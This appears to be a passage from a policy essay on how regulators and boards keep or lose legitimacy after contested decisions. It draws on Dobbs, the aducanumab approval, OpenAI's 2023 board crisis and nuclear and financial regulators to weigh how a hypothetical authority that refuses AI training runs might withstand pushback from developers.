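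In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the US Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, overturning *Roe v. Wade* (1973). No later fact could prove the ruling right or wrong, because the disagreement is about what the Constitution means and the morality of abortion. In Gibson's data, 63% of the public disapproved of the ruling, according to the University of Virginia's law school.

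Political scientists had good reason to expect this to do the Court little damage. According to the abstract of Gibson's *Losing Legitimacy*, earlier research had found that displeasure with a ruling usually has a negligible effect on support for the Court. The usual explanation is a "positivity bias". People hear about a ruling along with robes, a grand building and other symbols, which remind even those who hate the ruling that courts are different from politicians. Gibson told WashU (2022), his university's news service, that neither *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, nor the 2021 ruling that left the Affordable Care Act in place had undermined public support.

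Gibson compared five surveys that asked the same three questions about the Court as an institution. The table shows the share of people who gave no supportive answer to any of the three questions.

| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The fall from 45.0% to 40.7% was too small to distinguish from chance, but support in 2023 was still significantly lower than in July 2020. The damage therefore lasted at least six months. These surveys did not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show who changed their mind. Other events between March 2021 and July 2022, including the leak of the draft opinion and a major ruling on guns, may also have affected support.

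Gibson ties the loss more closely to *Dobbs* by looking at what people knew. In 2022, approval of the ruling and support for the Court were much more strongly linked among people who knew a lot about the ruling. By 2023 this effect of awareness had shrunk to about a third of its former size (from 0.43 to 0.15, with every variable running from 0 to 1). Among people who knew least about the ruling, approving of it made no detectable difference to support. Some of the link may run the other way, since people who already trusted the Court may have been readier to approve of the ruling.

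He suggests that people gradually absorb a single ruling into their general opinion of the Court's performance, and may eventually forget the ruling but keep the lower opinion. But their democratic values may also slowly restore their support, which political scientists call values-based regeneration. The 2023 data fit that idea, because adding these values to his model raised the share of variation in support that it explained from 26% to 44%. However, no survey taken just after *Dobbs* had measured the same values, so he could not tell whether the link between values and support had weakened and then recovered.

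Later evidence does not suggest a full recovery. Gibson cites Levendusky and colleagues (2024), who found that views of the Court's legitimacy had split along party lines to an unmatched degree. The Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 48% of Americans had a favourable view of the Court, down from 70% five years earlier. Favourability mixes specific and diffuse support, so this drop partly reflects dislike of later rulings.

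The Court nevertheless kept its powers. President Biden proposed 18-year terms for the justices in 2024, but Congress did not act. *Dobbs* returned the question of abortion to the states, so its opponents could also seek change there. Voters in Michigan and Ohio put abortion rights into their state constitutions, which may have taken some pressure off the Court. By contrast, state voters could not approve a training run that a national authority had refused.

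### The approval of aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it later sold as Aduhelm, because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In the final data, one trial showed a benefit and the other, identical in design, did not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then worked with Biogen to find out why.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and one was uncertain. The following April an internal FDA council also viewed ordinary approval unfavourably, and the agency switched to accelerated approval, a faster route that requires only an effect on a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of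 people with Alzheimer's. The FDA reviewed the drug on this basis for three weeks and approved it on 7 June 2021.

The FDA never asked the committee about accelerated approval, so the committee did not quite vote against what the agency did. The actual events were arguably worse for the agency. Billy Dunn, the head of its neuroscience office, had told the committee, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. The agency then approved the drug using amyloid as a surrogate.

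Three members of the FDA committee resigned within days. They were a third of the members from outside government (WHYY, *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*). Two House committees opened an investigation on 25 June. Two weeks later the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate too (Advisory Board, *Acting FDA Commissioner calls for investigation into controversial Alzheimer's drug approval*, 2021).

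Nobody could prove that aducanumab didn't work, so investigators concentrated on how the FDA had approved it. After 18 months and more than 500,000 pages of documents, the staff of two House committees published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing for the advisory committee, although the FDA's statisticians disagreed with its conclusions. The agency admitted that it had no "clear record" of its informal contacts with the company. People disputing the refusal of a training run would look for the same kind of evidence, because flaws in procedure can be documented even when the decision itself can't be checked.

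The drug failed commercially before the scientific dispute was settled. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year and expected Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, to cover more than 85% of its target patients. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage to people in certain clinical trials. Biogen (2024) announced in January 2024 that it would move resources from the drug to a newer one, and it ended the trial meant to confirm the benefit. The company said the decision was not related to safety or efficacy, and that it had found no partner or outside financing, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024).

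Lecanemab and donanemab, two later drugs that also remove amyloid, have received ordinary approval. This makes the FDA's theory about amyloid seem more plausible than its critics thought, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and nobody is now running the trial that could show it.

In December 2022, the month of the House report, Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approval. The agency could now insist that a confirming trial be under way before approval, and it had a quicker way to withdraw a drug. The inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025) reported concerns about the approvals of aducanumab and two other drugs, out of 24 examined. The FDA rejected one of the report's two recommendations, that it define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. HHS OIG closed that recommendation, still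 unimplemented, in May 2026.

Long-standing trust in the FDA probably helped, though neither investigation measured it. The FDA also had an easier problem than a compute authority would have after refusing a training run. Its approval only permitted doctors to prescribe the drug, so Medicare could decline to pay for it, and doctors and patients could decline to use it. Critics could limit the effect of the decision without taking away the FDA's power to make it. A refusal stops the run, so anyone who wants to undo it has to attack the authority.

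### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the board had appointed, reportedly threatened to leave unless the directors showed him evidence. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

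The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately stated its reasons in public. The firm also found that a loss of trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer its concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

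OpenAI kept the full report on Altman's ouster private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. Altman was running the company again when it released the summary, so outsiders had to take its word for what the evidence showed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) describes the dispute as still unresolved.

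#### What has changed at OpenAI since

The October 2025 restructuring left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the commercial company. The Foundation owns 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. The safety committee can halt a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a rule that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security (WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards this rule as the most important concession. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

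The two boards still have mostly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors without a seat on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Stokel-Walker adds that under OpenAI's own framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can intervene.

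Most of these changes strengthen legal powers, but the 2023 board already had enough legal power to dismiss Altman. It lost because the staff could leave, and they still can. The involvement of two attorneys general is more useful, because a director who halted a release could now point to a public agreement and to officials with an interest in enforcing it.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Supreme Court | FDA | OpenAI's board |
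|---|---|---|---|
| Prior support | High, after more than two centuries | Long-standing trust as a regulator | Little, inside or outside the company |
| Published reasons | Full opinion and dissent | Memoranda, including internal disagreement | One short statement |
| Who could retaliate | Congress and voters, slowly | Advisers, Congress and Medicare, within months or years | Staff and investors, within days |
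| What happened | Ruling stands; support fell | Biogen ended sales; the agency gained powers | Board reversed the dismissal; most of its members left |

The cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they do show that published reasons are not enough to keep support. The justices published more than 200 pages in *Dobbs*, and the Court still lost a good deal of it. OpenAI's directors had clear legal power, but that was not enough to make their decision last.

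The explanation that best fits the outcomes is how quickly the losers could retaliate and how much they could hurt the institution. Opponents of *Dobbs* could not withhold anything the Court needed to operate, whereas OpenAI could not have operated without its staff. Prior support seems to have protected the Court and the FDA as institutions, even while people attacked their decisions.

Reasons may matter most to people inclined to defend a decision. Lawyers who supported *Dobbs* could quote the opinion, but nobody could defend Altman's dismissal in any detail, and even the replacement the directors chose wanted to know why they had fired him. But an agency that publishes its reasons has to keep them consistent. FDA advisers resigned partly because they could compare what the agency had told them in November with what it announced in June.

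### What a refused developer could do

Suppose the invented authority refuses the run of 3 × 10^26 operations by four votes to three, after following every step of its procedure. The developer loses the most. Its staff probably hold shares, as OpenAI's did, and its investors, chip suppliers and cloud providers lose business. Officials who wanted their country's companies to stay ahead of a rival country's will be angry too. If the run was dangerous, everyone else has benefited, but nobody can show the benefit.

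The losses would also be sudden and easy to report. If the developer had a market value of $1 trillion and the refusal cut its share price by 5%, shareholders would lose $50 billion in a day. The authority would have its two-page summary to offer in response.

#### Going to court

The appeal tribunal described earlier would hear the case first, and the developer could then go to the ordinary courts. Such disputes can take years, as an FDA case shows. In 2020 the agency announced that it would withdraw a drug for preventing premature births because a trial had failed to confirm any benefit. The manufacturer demanded a hearing, which took place two years later, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, as HHS OIG describes. The delay helped the manufacturer, which could keep selling the drug, but it would hurt a developer refused approval, whose chips would sit idle during the dispute.

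The developer would therefore ask a judge to let the run begin while the case continued. Granting the request would practically decide the case, because the run takes 117 days, less than most lawsuits, and the danger the authority feared would exist as soon as the model did. A statute could forbid such interim orders, but a developer that eventually won would then have lost months for nothing.

A developer would also argue that the authority had approved something similar before. This argument can be strong, as the FDA has found. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, over the objections of its own review team. Between 2019 and 2021 it approved three more drugs on similar evidence. It approved one of them only after the manufacturer won an appeal, and a reviewer of another doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals. If the compute authority approved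 one doubtful run because a company pressed hard for it, every later applicant could demand the same treatment.

#### Lobbying

The developer could ask the legislature to raise the threshold, shorten the deadlines or abolish the authority. Other developers would soon have the same grievance. The careful authority in the earlier example refuses nearly 12% of applications. If each of ten companies submitted one application a year, about 71% of them would be refused at least once within ten years. The authority's seven members would then have antagonized most of the industry they regulate.

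Developers whose runs the authority had approved would gain from a rival's refusal, but they might not defend the authority, because they would be applying again next year and might prefer a weak one. The public is too large and too little affected to defend it in their place. Gibson's results on awareness suggest that most people who hardly knew about the authority would not hold a refusal against it, but they wouldn't write to their representatives to save it either.

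#### Moving abroad

Moving a run of this size would be slow, because the developer would need another site for its 100,000 chips and export rules might stop it from shipping them. It could more easily build its next data centre in a friendlier country, or split the work into runs below the threshold. The statute could cover any company that does business in the regulating country, wherever it trains its models, but the company might sell them abroad through a new owner.

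The threat to leave might be enough on its own. OpenAI's staff never went to Microsoft. They only had to convince the directors that they would, and a government that feared losing its leading AI company to a rival state might be just as easily convinced that the company would go.

#### Appealing to the president

In June 2026 Anthropic negotiated with the officials who had restricted its models, because those officials could reverse their decision. The members of an insulated authority would be harder to bargain with, so a developer that was refused approval would turn to the president. In the United States, he could probably dismiss the members at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*, though he might not need to dismiss them to get the decision changed.

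If the authority's permission is only a legal document, someone else has to punish a developer that starts a training run without it, and federal prosecutors answer to the president. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the order several times, and TikTok kept operating.

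A developer with a similar promise could start its run immediately. A later president might prosecute, but a large lead over competitors might be worth the fine. If the chips instead check for four members' signatures, a promise not to prosecute would not be enough to start the run. The president would have to replace members or find some way to make them sign, and either would be much more visible.

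### Why the authority could not answer

A developer that is refused approval can dispute the decision at a press conference. It owns most of the confidential information in the file, so it can publish the test results that make its plan look safe and withhold the others. It can also quote the three members who voted for approval. It may have hundreds of millions of customers, and it can present its case to them every time they open its product.

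The authority's members know about the other results but cannot safely release test questions, dangerous transcripts or state intelligence. The statute could provide that a developer loses its right to confidentiality once it publishes part of its file. The members could then reveal trade secrets in reply, but still not the dangerous material, which would often be their best reason for refusing.

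The dispute over aducanumab was different, because critics used the FDA's data and its statisticians' objections against the agency, and its defenders could answer from the same documents. An outside expert who resigned from the compute authority in protest could tell a newspaper that she disagreed, but not what she had seen. An expert who thought the refusal was right would be under the same restriction. People would have to decide whom to believe, and those who had wanted an approval would tend to think the procedure unfair anyway, as in the Swedish experiments.

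The tribunal could examine the whole file and confirm that the evidence supported the refusal. This would reassure people who trust judges, who might have diffuse support that the authority lacks. Everyone else would still have to take officials' word about evidence they cannot see. Toner was able to give her account of Altman's dismissal six months after it happened, but a member of the compute authority who publicly explained a disputed decision might go to prison.

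## What happens after a decision that turns out to be a mistake?

A later event sometimes settles a dispute over a decision by showing that the regulator was wrong. A meltdown at a licensed reactor happens at a known time and place and usually leads to an official inquiry, so the whole country learns of the mistake at once. Needless refusals and delays only leave people without something, such as a drug that patients abroad already take, and years may pass before anyone measures the loss.

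### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no measurable effect on health. A valve had stuck in the same way in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, knew about that incident and did not warn other plants.

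The NRC was insulated in much the same way as the invented authority, with five commissioners on fixed terms. Congress had created it in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, both previously handled by one agency. After the accident, President Carter set up an inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the separation had not worked. The inquiry found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had neglected overall safety, and one NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still trying to nurture a growing industry.

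The Kemeny Commission wanted to end much of the agency's insulation. It proposed replacing the five-member body with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at any time. An outside committee of up to 15 people, including state governors and members of the public, would report on the agency at least once a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time independent experts, would be able to raise any safety issue in a licensing case and demand a formal reply.

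Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, said he agreed fully with the recommendations but rejected the main one, keeping the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners. His reorganisation plan, printed in the U.S. Code (1980), left them in charge of policy, rules and individual cases, which he thought needed "collegial deliberation". The chairman took over daily management and could act alone in an emergency.

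GAO, Congress's auditor, took a similar view. Its January 1980 report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, blamed the commissioners' lack of leadership for the agency's "slow, indecisive, and cautious performance". GAO still thought a commission "clearly superior" to a single administrator for deciding policy. The NRC opposed Carter's plan, which strengthened the chairman's office. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, Ahearne (1980), who was the chairman, told Congress on the commissioners' behalf that the plan would cause "friction and distrust", but added that he disagreed with parts of their statement.

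Carter also supported a pause in licensing, but only for six months, because he wanted new plants to replace imported oil. The NRC issued its next full-power licence in August 1980. The agency was only four years old when the accident happened, yet it kept its independence and its veto after an official inquiry had recommended abolishing its governing board. It probably helped that the country wanted more reactors and needed somebody to license them.

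### Fukushima

Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In February 2011 the agency approved ten more years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor. A month later a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. Refusing the extension would not have prevented this, because the reactor had not yet reached the end of its first 40 years. The regulator's real failure was that, for years before the accident, it had known the plant might face a larger tsunami than its designers had assumed and had not made the owner prepare for one.

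An inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament, the Diet, concluded that the nuclear regulators lacked expertise, had postponed some rules and had let companies choose whether to follow others. It described this as regulatory capture and called the regulators' independence "a mockery". The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report* quotes these findings and explains what followed. In January 2012 the cabinet proposed a new body inside the Environment Ministry. Members of the Diet thought this was too weak and replaced the bill with their own, which created an authority that no minister supervises. The authority began work on 19 September 2012 with five members, and the old agency closed. The Japan Times' *NRA gets strict, must prove credibility* (2013) describes the aim as avoiding the old agency's cosy ties with the industry.

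Kemeny's inquiry blamed confused leadership in a body that was already independent of the president, so it proposed more presidential control. The Japanese inquiry blamed dependence on a ministry and an industry, and the Diet responded by making the regulator more independent. After an accident, politicians tend to change whichever feature of the regulator the inquiry blamed, so the result can be either more political control or less.

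The new authority took over most of its staff from the old one, but it has been much stricter. Every reactor had to meet new standards before restarting. By the end of 2024 only 14 had done so, and the authority had refused one, at Tsuruga, because of a possible active fault beneath it. The International House of Japan (IHJ 2026) reports that Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked for the Diet's inquiry, criticizes the authority's "homework style" rules, under which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. Shiina prefers the American approach of setting an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and letting the company decide how to meet it. A list of named tests for training runs would be open to the same criticism.

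### The drug lag

In the 1970s, critics argued that the FDA's approval process kept useful drugs from patients. After thalidomide, Congress had passed a law in 1962 that required drug companies to prove their drugs were effective as well as safe. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs that reached patients in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States, a difference Wardell called the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained from being spared ineffective ones.

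Even with another country for comparison, it was hard to tell which delays were mistakes. Wardell thought that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could badly damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA's caution about practolol now looked wise. But other drugs of the same type did prevent deaths among heart attack survivors, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

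For years, the charge that the FDA wrongly failed to approve drugs had little effect. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

People with AIDS changed this, because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators from ACT UP and allied groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. Eight days later the agency announced that it could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second of the usual three phases of trials.

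The protest was only part of the cause. The FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 after a review of less than four months, and Vice President George Bush had asked for faster procedures before the demonstration. But activists kept up the pressure and later helped plan trials. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which it used for aducanumab in 2021. Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees in return for promises to decide most applications within a year and urgent ones within six months. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade.

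The FDA thus kept its veto, and it gained money and staff because critics said it was too slow. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, a 90-day limit on reviewing training runs would lead to some wrongful approvals in its final weeks.

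Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999 after a fast review, became the best-known wrongful approval of the period. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Senators criticized the agency, and in 2007 Congress responded by giving it more power, including the power to require further studies of drugs already on sale.

### Why visible victims pull regulators towards caution

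Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, gives the best-known explanation of what Schmidt had noticed. He argues, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation for protecting patients. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims are identifiable patients under a doctor's care, and withdrawing the drug does not restore the agency's reputation. If it waits, it can still approve the drug later, when it knows more. Patients who die in the meantime seldom learn that the drug would have saved them.

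A simple case shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose approving a dangerous model would kill 1,000 people, while refusing a safe one would lead to 100 deaths by delaying a medical discovery. An authority that counted all deaths equally would approve a run if the chance of danger was below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose the public blames the authority's members for 90% of the deaths that follow a wrongful approval and 5% of those that follow a wrongful refusal. Members who wanted to avoid blame would weigh 900 deaths against 5, and would refuse any run with more than a 0.55% chance of being dangerous. That limit is about sixteen times stricter than the one that would save the most lives. These weights are invented, but less lopsided blame could also distort a decision.

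Delay can also damage an agency's reputation if people notice who is waiting. Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs sooner when newspapers and television gave the disease more coverage, and when the richest patient group for that disease had more money. Diseases differ in many other ways, so money and coverage may not be the whole cause. Still, the AIDS protests fit the pattern, since activists made the delay as visible as the harm from a bad drug.

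The people who would benefit from a refused model are harder to organise than AIDS patients, because they don't know what it would have discovered, but the developer is richer than any patient group. Carpenter's findings therefore suggest that fear of a disaster would make a compute authority cautious towards everyone, while impatient applicants would make it hurry, most of all for the largest companies.

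### A nuclear regulator accused of too much caution

The NRC has faced both charges. When Carter died in December 2024, its chair, Christopher Hanson, credited him with helping to lay the foundation for a "robust, effective regulatory framework" (NRC, 2024). By then most of Congress thought that framework too slow. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 and President Biden signed that July, required the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor.

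On 23 May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, ordered a rewrite of its rules and called for staff cuts. He criticised the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the downsides of doing so, citing as evidence that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

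That figure does not prove that the NRC was wrong. After 1978 American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high. They also cancelled dozens they had already ordered. The two new reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, mostly because of construction problems. Slow licensing and changing rules did add to the cost of nuclear power, but nobody can say how many reactors utilities would have built under a quicker regulator.

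On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Hanson, who by then was an ordinary commissioner. Hanson said the president had given no cause, although the law required one. A year later the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission removed most of the doubt that a president may do this. The president can now remove the nuclear regulator's leaders, which is close to what Kemeny's inquiry proposed in 1979. The inquiry wanted that control so that the regulator would take safety more seriously, but Trump has used it to speed up licensing.

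In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the agency's most consequential in a generation. A broader set of proposals followed in September. According to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, they were meant to remove outdated requirements and make more use of risk estimates.

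The first major change to become final was narrower. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may now rely on test data from demonstration reactors run for the Energy and War departments. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their own reactor differs. It also reports that a week later, on 30 October, the NRC finished a rule meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

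In November the NRC changed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that Kemeny's inquiry had wanted to strengthen. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the panel will concentrate on designs and issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The inquiry also thought the panel should not have to review every application, but it would have let the panel choose its own cases and argue them in hearings. The NRC has instead defined the panel's scope itself.

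None of these changes is obviously dangerous on its own, but the general instruction is more worrying. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the executive order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974, and Japan did so in 2012 after an accident. If politicians decided that a compute authority had refused too many runs, they might similarly tell it to help the national AI industry. A decade without accidents afterwards would be weak evidence that the politicians had been right, as the earlier calculation about rare disasters showed.

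### The Federal Reserve and the inflation of 2021

The Federal Reserve's mistake was easier to see. Prices were rising by 5% a year in May 2021 and by 7% in December, against a target of 2%. For most of that year the Fed described the high inflation as largely temporary, and it kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. Jerome Powell, then the chair, accepted that with hindsight it would probably have been better to raise rates sooner. It is less clear how much that would have helped. The economists Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages had caused most of the early rise, and interest rates have little effect on those.

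Trust fell quickly. The polling company Gallup asks Americans each spring how much confidence they have in various leaders on the economy. The share with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Powell fell from 55% in 2021 to 43% in 2022 and 36% in 2023, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded for a Fed chair. Confidence in President Biden fell by a similar amount, from 57% to 35%, though he did not set interest rates. People seem to have blamed everyone in charge of the economy, so the Fed's misjudgement probably explains only part of the fall.

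Politicians were more forgiving. In May 2022, with inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed Powell for a second term by 80 votes to 19. Congress did not take away any of the Fed's powers.

The serious pressure came from Trump three years later. During 2025 he repeatedly demanded lower rates and threatened to dismiss Powell. In August he tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations about her mortgages, but the Supreme Court sided with her in June 2026. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation connected with his testimony about renovating the Fed's buildings. He called it a pretext for punishing the Fed over interest rates.

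Very little of this pressure seems to stem from the 2021 mistake. Trump had attacked Powell over rates in 2018 and 2019, before the mistake. The Fed had erred by keeping rates too low for too long, yet Trump was demanding that it lower them. By nicknaming Powell "Too Late", he did use the Fed's poor record on timing as an argument. A president who wants control of a central bank can use an old error to justify taking it, even though he would probably have wanted control anyway.

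The error may have had more influence on who replaced Powell. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, who had been one of the Fed's sharpest critics over the inflation. Warsh faced his first rate decision in June 2026 with inflation high again, according to Scripps News' *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely* (2026). Two weeks later he said the Fed would stay independent and bring inflation down. ABC News took this to mean that Trump would probably not get his rate cuts (*Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026).

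Financial regulators faced harsher consequences after the banking crisis of 2007–08, which cost the public far more than a late rise in interest rates. Gadinis (2012) argues in *From Independence to Politics in Financial Regulation* that the crisis put the whole model of independent regulation under attack. The American reform law of 2010 made the Treasury Secretary, a politician, chair of a new council that watches for threats to the financial system, and required the Secretary's approval for the Fed's emergency lending programmes. It also gave the Fed more banks to supervise. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen the failed bank Washington Mutual and the parent company of the insurer AIG, and gave most of its work to other regulators. The firms it supervised had funded the office through fees, and some had chosen it as their regulator. Applicants would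 also fund the invented authority, but they could not choose a different regulator.

### Which agencies do governments abolish?

Statistical studies cover hundreds of agencies, including those whose mistakes never became famous. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 American agencies created since 1946 and found that 251, or 59%, had ended by 1997. Other agencies usually took over their work.

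The main cause Lewis identified was a change of political control. An agency's risk of abolition in any given year was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since nobody was left to defend the agency. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that politicians abolish agencies only after learning about them, so the risk doesn't simply fall with age. A compute authority would therefore not be safe just because it had survived its first year or two.

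Lewis had data on politics, war, unemployment and size, but no measure of whether an agency had made a mistake, and he doubts that such a measure could be neutral. In 1950 and 1951, investigations into the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, persuaded both parties that outsiders had improperly influenced its loans. Democrats wanted to reorganise it, but Republicans wanted to abolish it and did so after winning the White House and Congress in 1952. The new administration also abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had angered members of Congress. A compute authority would also make forecasts that powerful people disliked.

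#### Whether insulation helps

Agencies insulated from presidents last longer. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimates that a regulatory agency has about a 48% chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. He argues that presidents change agencies' policies more abruptly than Congress does, so an agency protected from presidents is less likely to provoke Congress into abolishing it. Commissions were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head, unless they had protections such as fixed terms and a limit on how many members could come from one party.

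Lewis published his model's coefficients, so it is possible to work out what they imply for a regulatory commission created by statute.

| Protection of the members | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 26% |
| Fixed terms | 79% | 36% |
| Fixed terms and a limit on members from one party | 95% | 69% |

The invented authority has fixed terms but no party limit, so it belongs in the middle row. An American version might belong closer to the top row now that presidents can probably dismiss commissioners at will. These percentages are rough. Only 23 of the agencies had party limits, and the different protections usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lewis also counted every agency's ending the same way, whatever the reason. For example, the government merged four narcotics agencies into the Drug Enforcement Administration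 to strengthen enforcement, not to punish anyone.

#### Britain

In Britain a government with a majority can abolish almost any public body, so agencies ought to be less insulated from politics there. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. In any year, regulators were about half as likely to end as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Governments far from a body's founders on the left–right scale were no more likely to abolish it. Greasley and Hanretty think that governments value their reputation for keeping promises, which fits Majone's argument for delegation.

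Two British cases show how regulators and politicians can be held responsible for mistakes. The National Lottery's regulator lost its director-general in 1998, after Parliament's accounts committee had criticised him and a libel trial had gone badly. The new Labour government, which already wanted stronger regulation, replaced the office with a commission. The Food Standards Agency, set up in 2000 after a series of food scares, survived a government that considered abolishing it in 2010 but lost its responsibility for labelling. When horse meat turned up in beef ready meals in 2013, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes, and the politicians who had weakened the agency had to share the blame.

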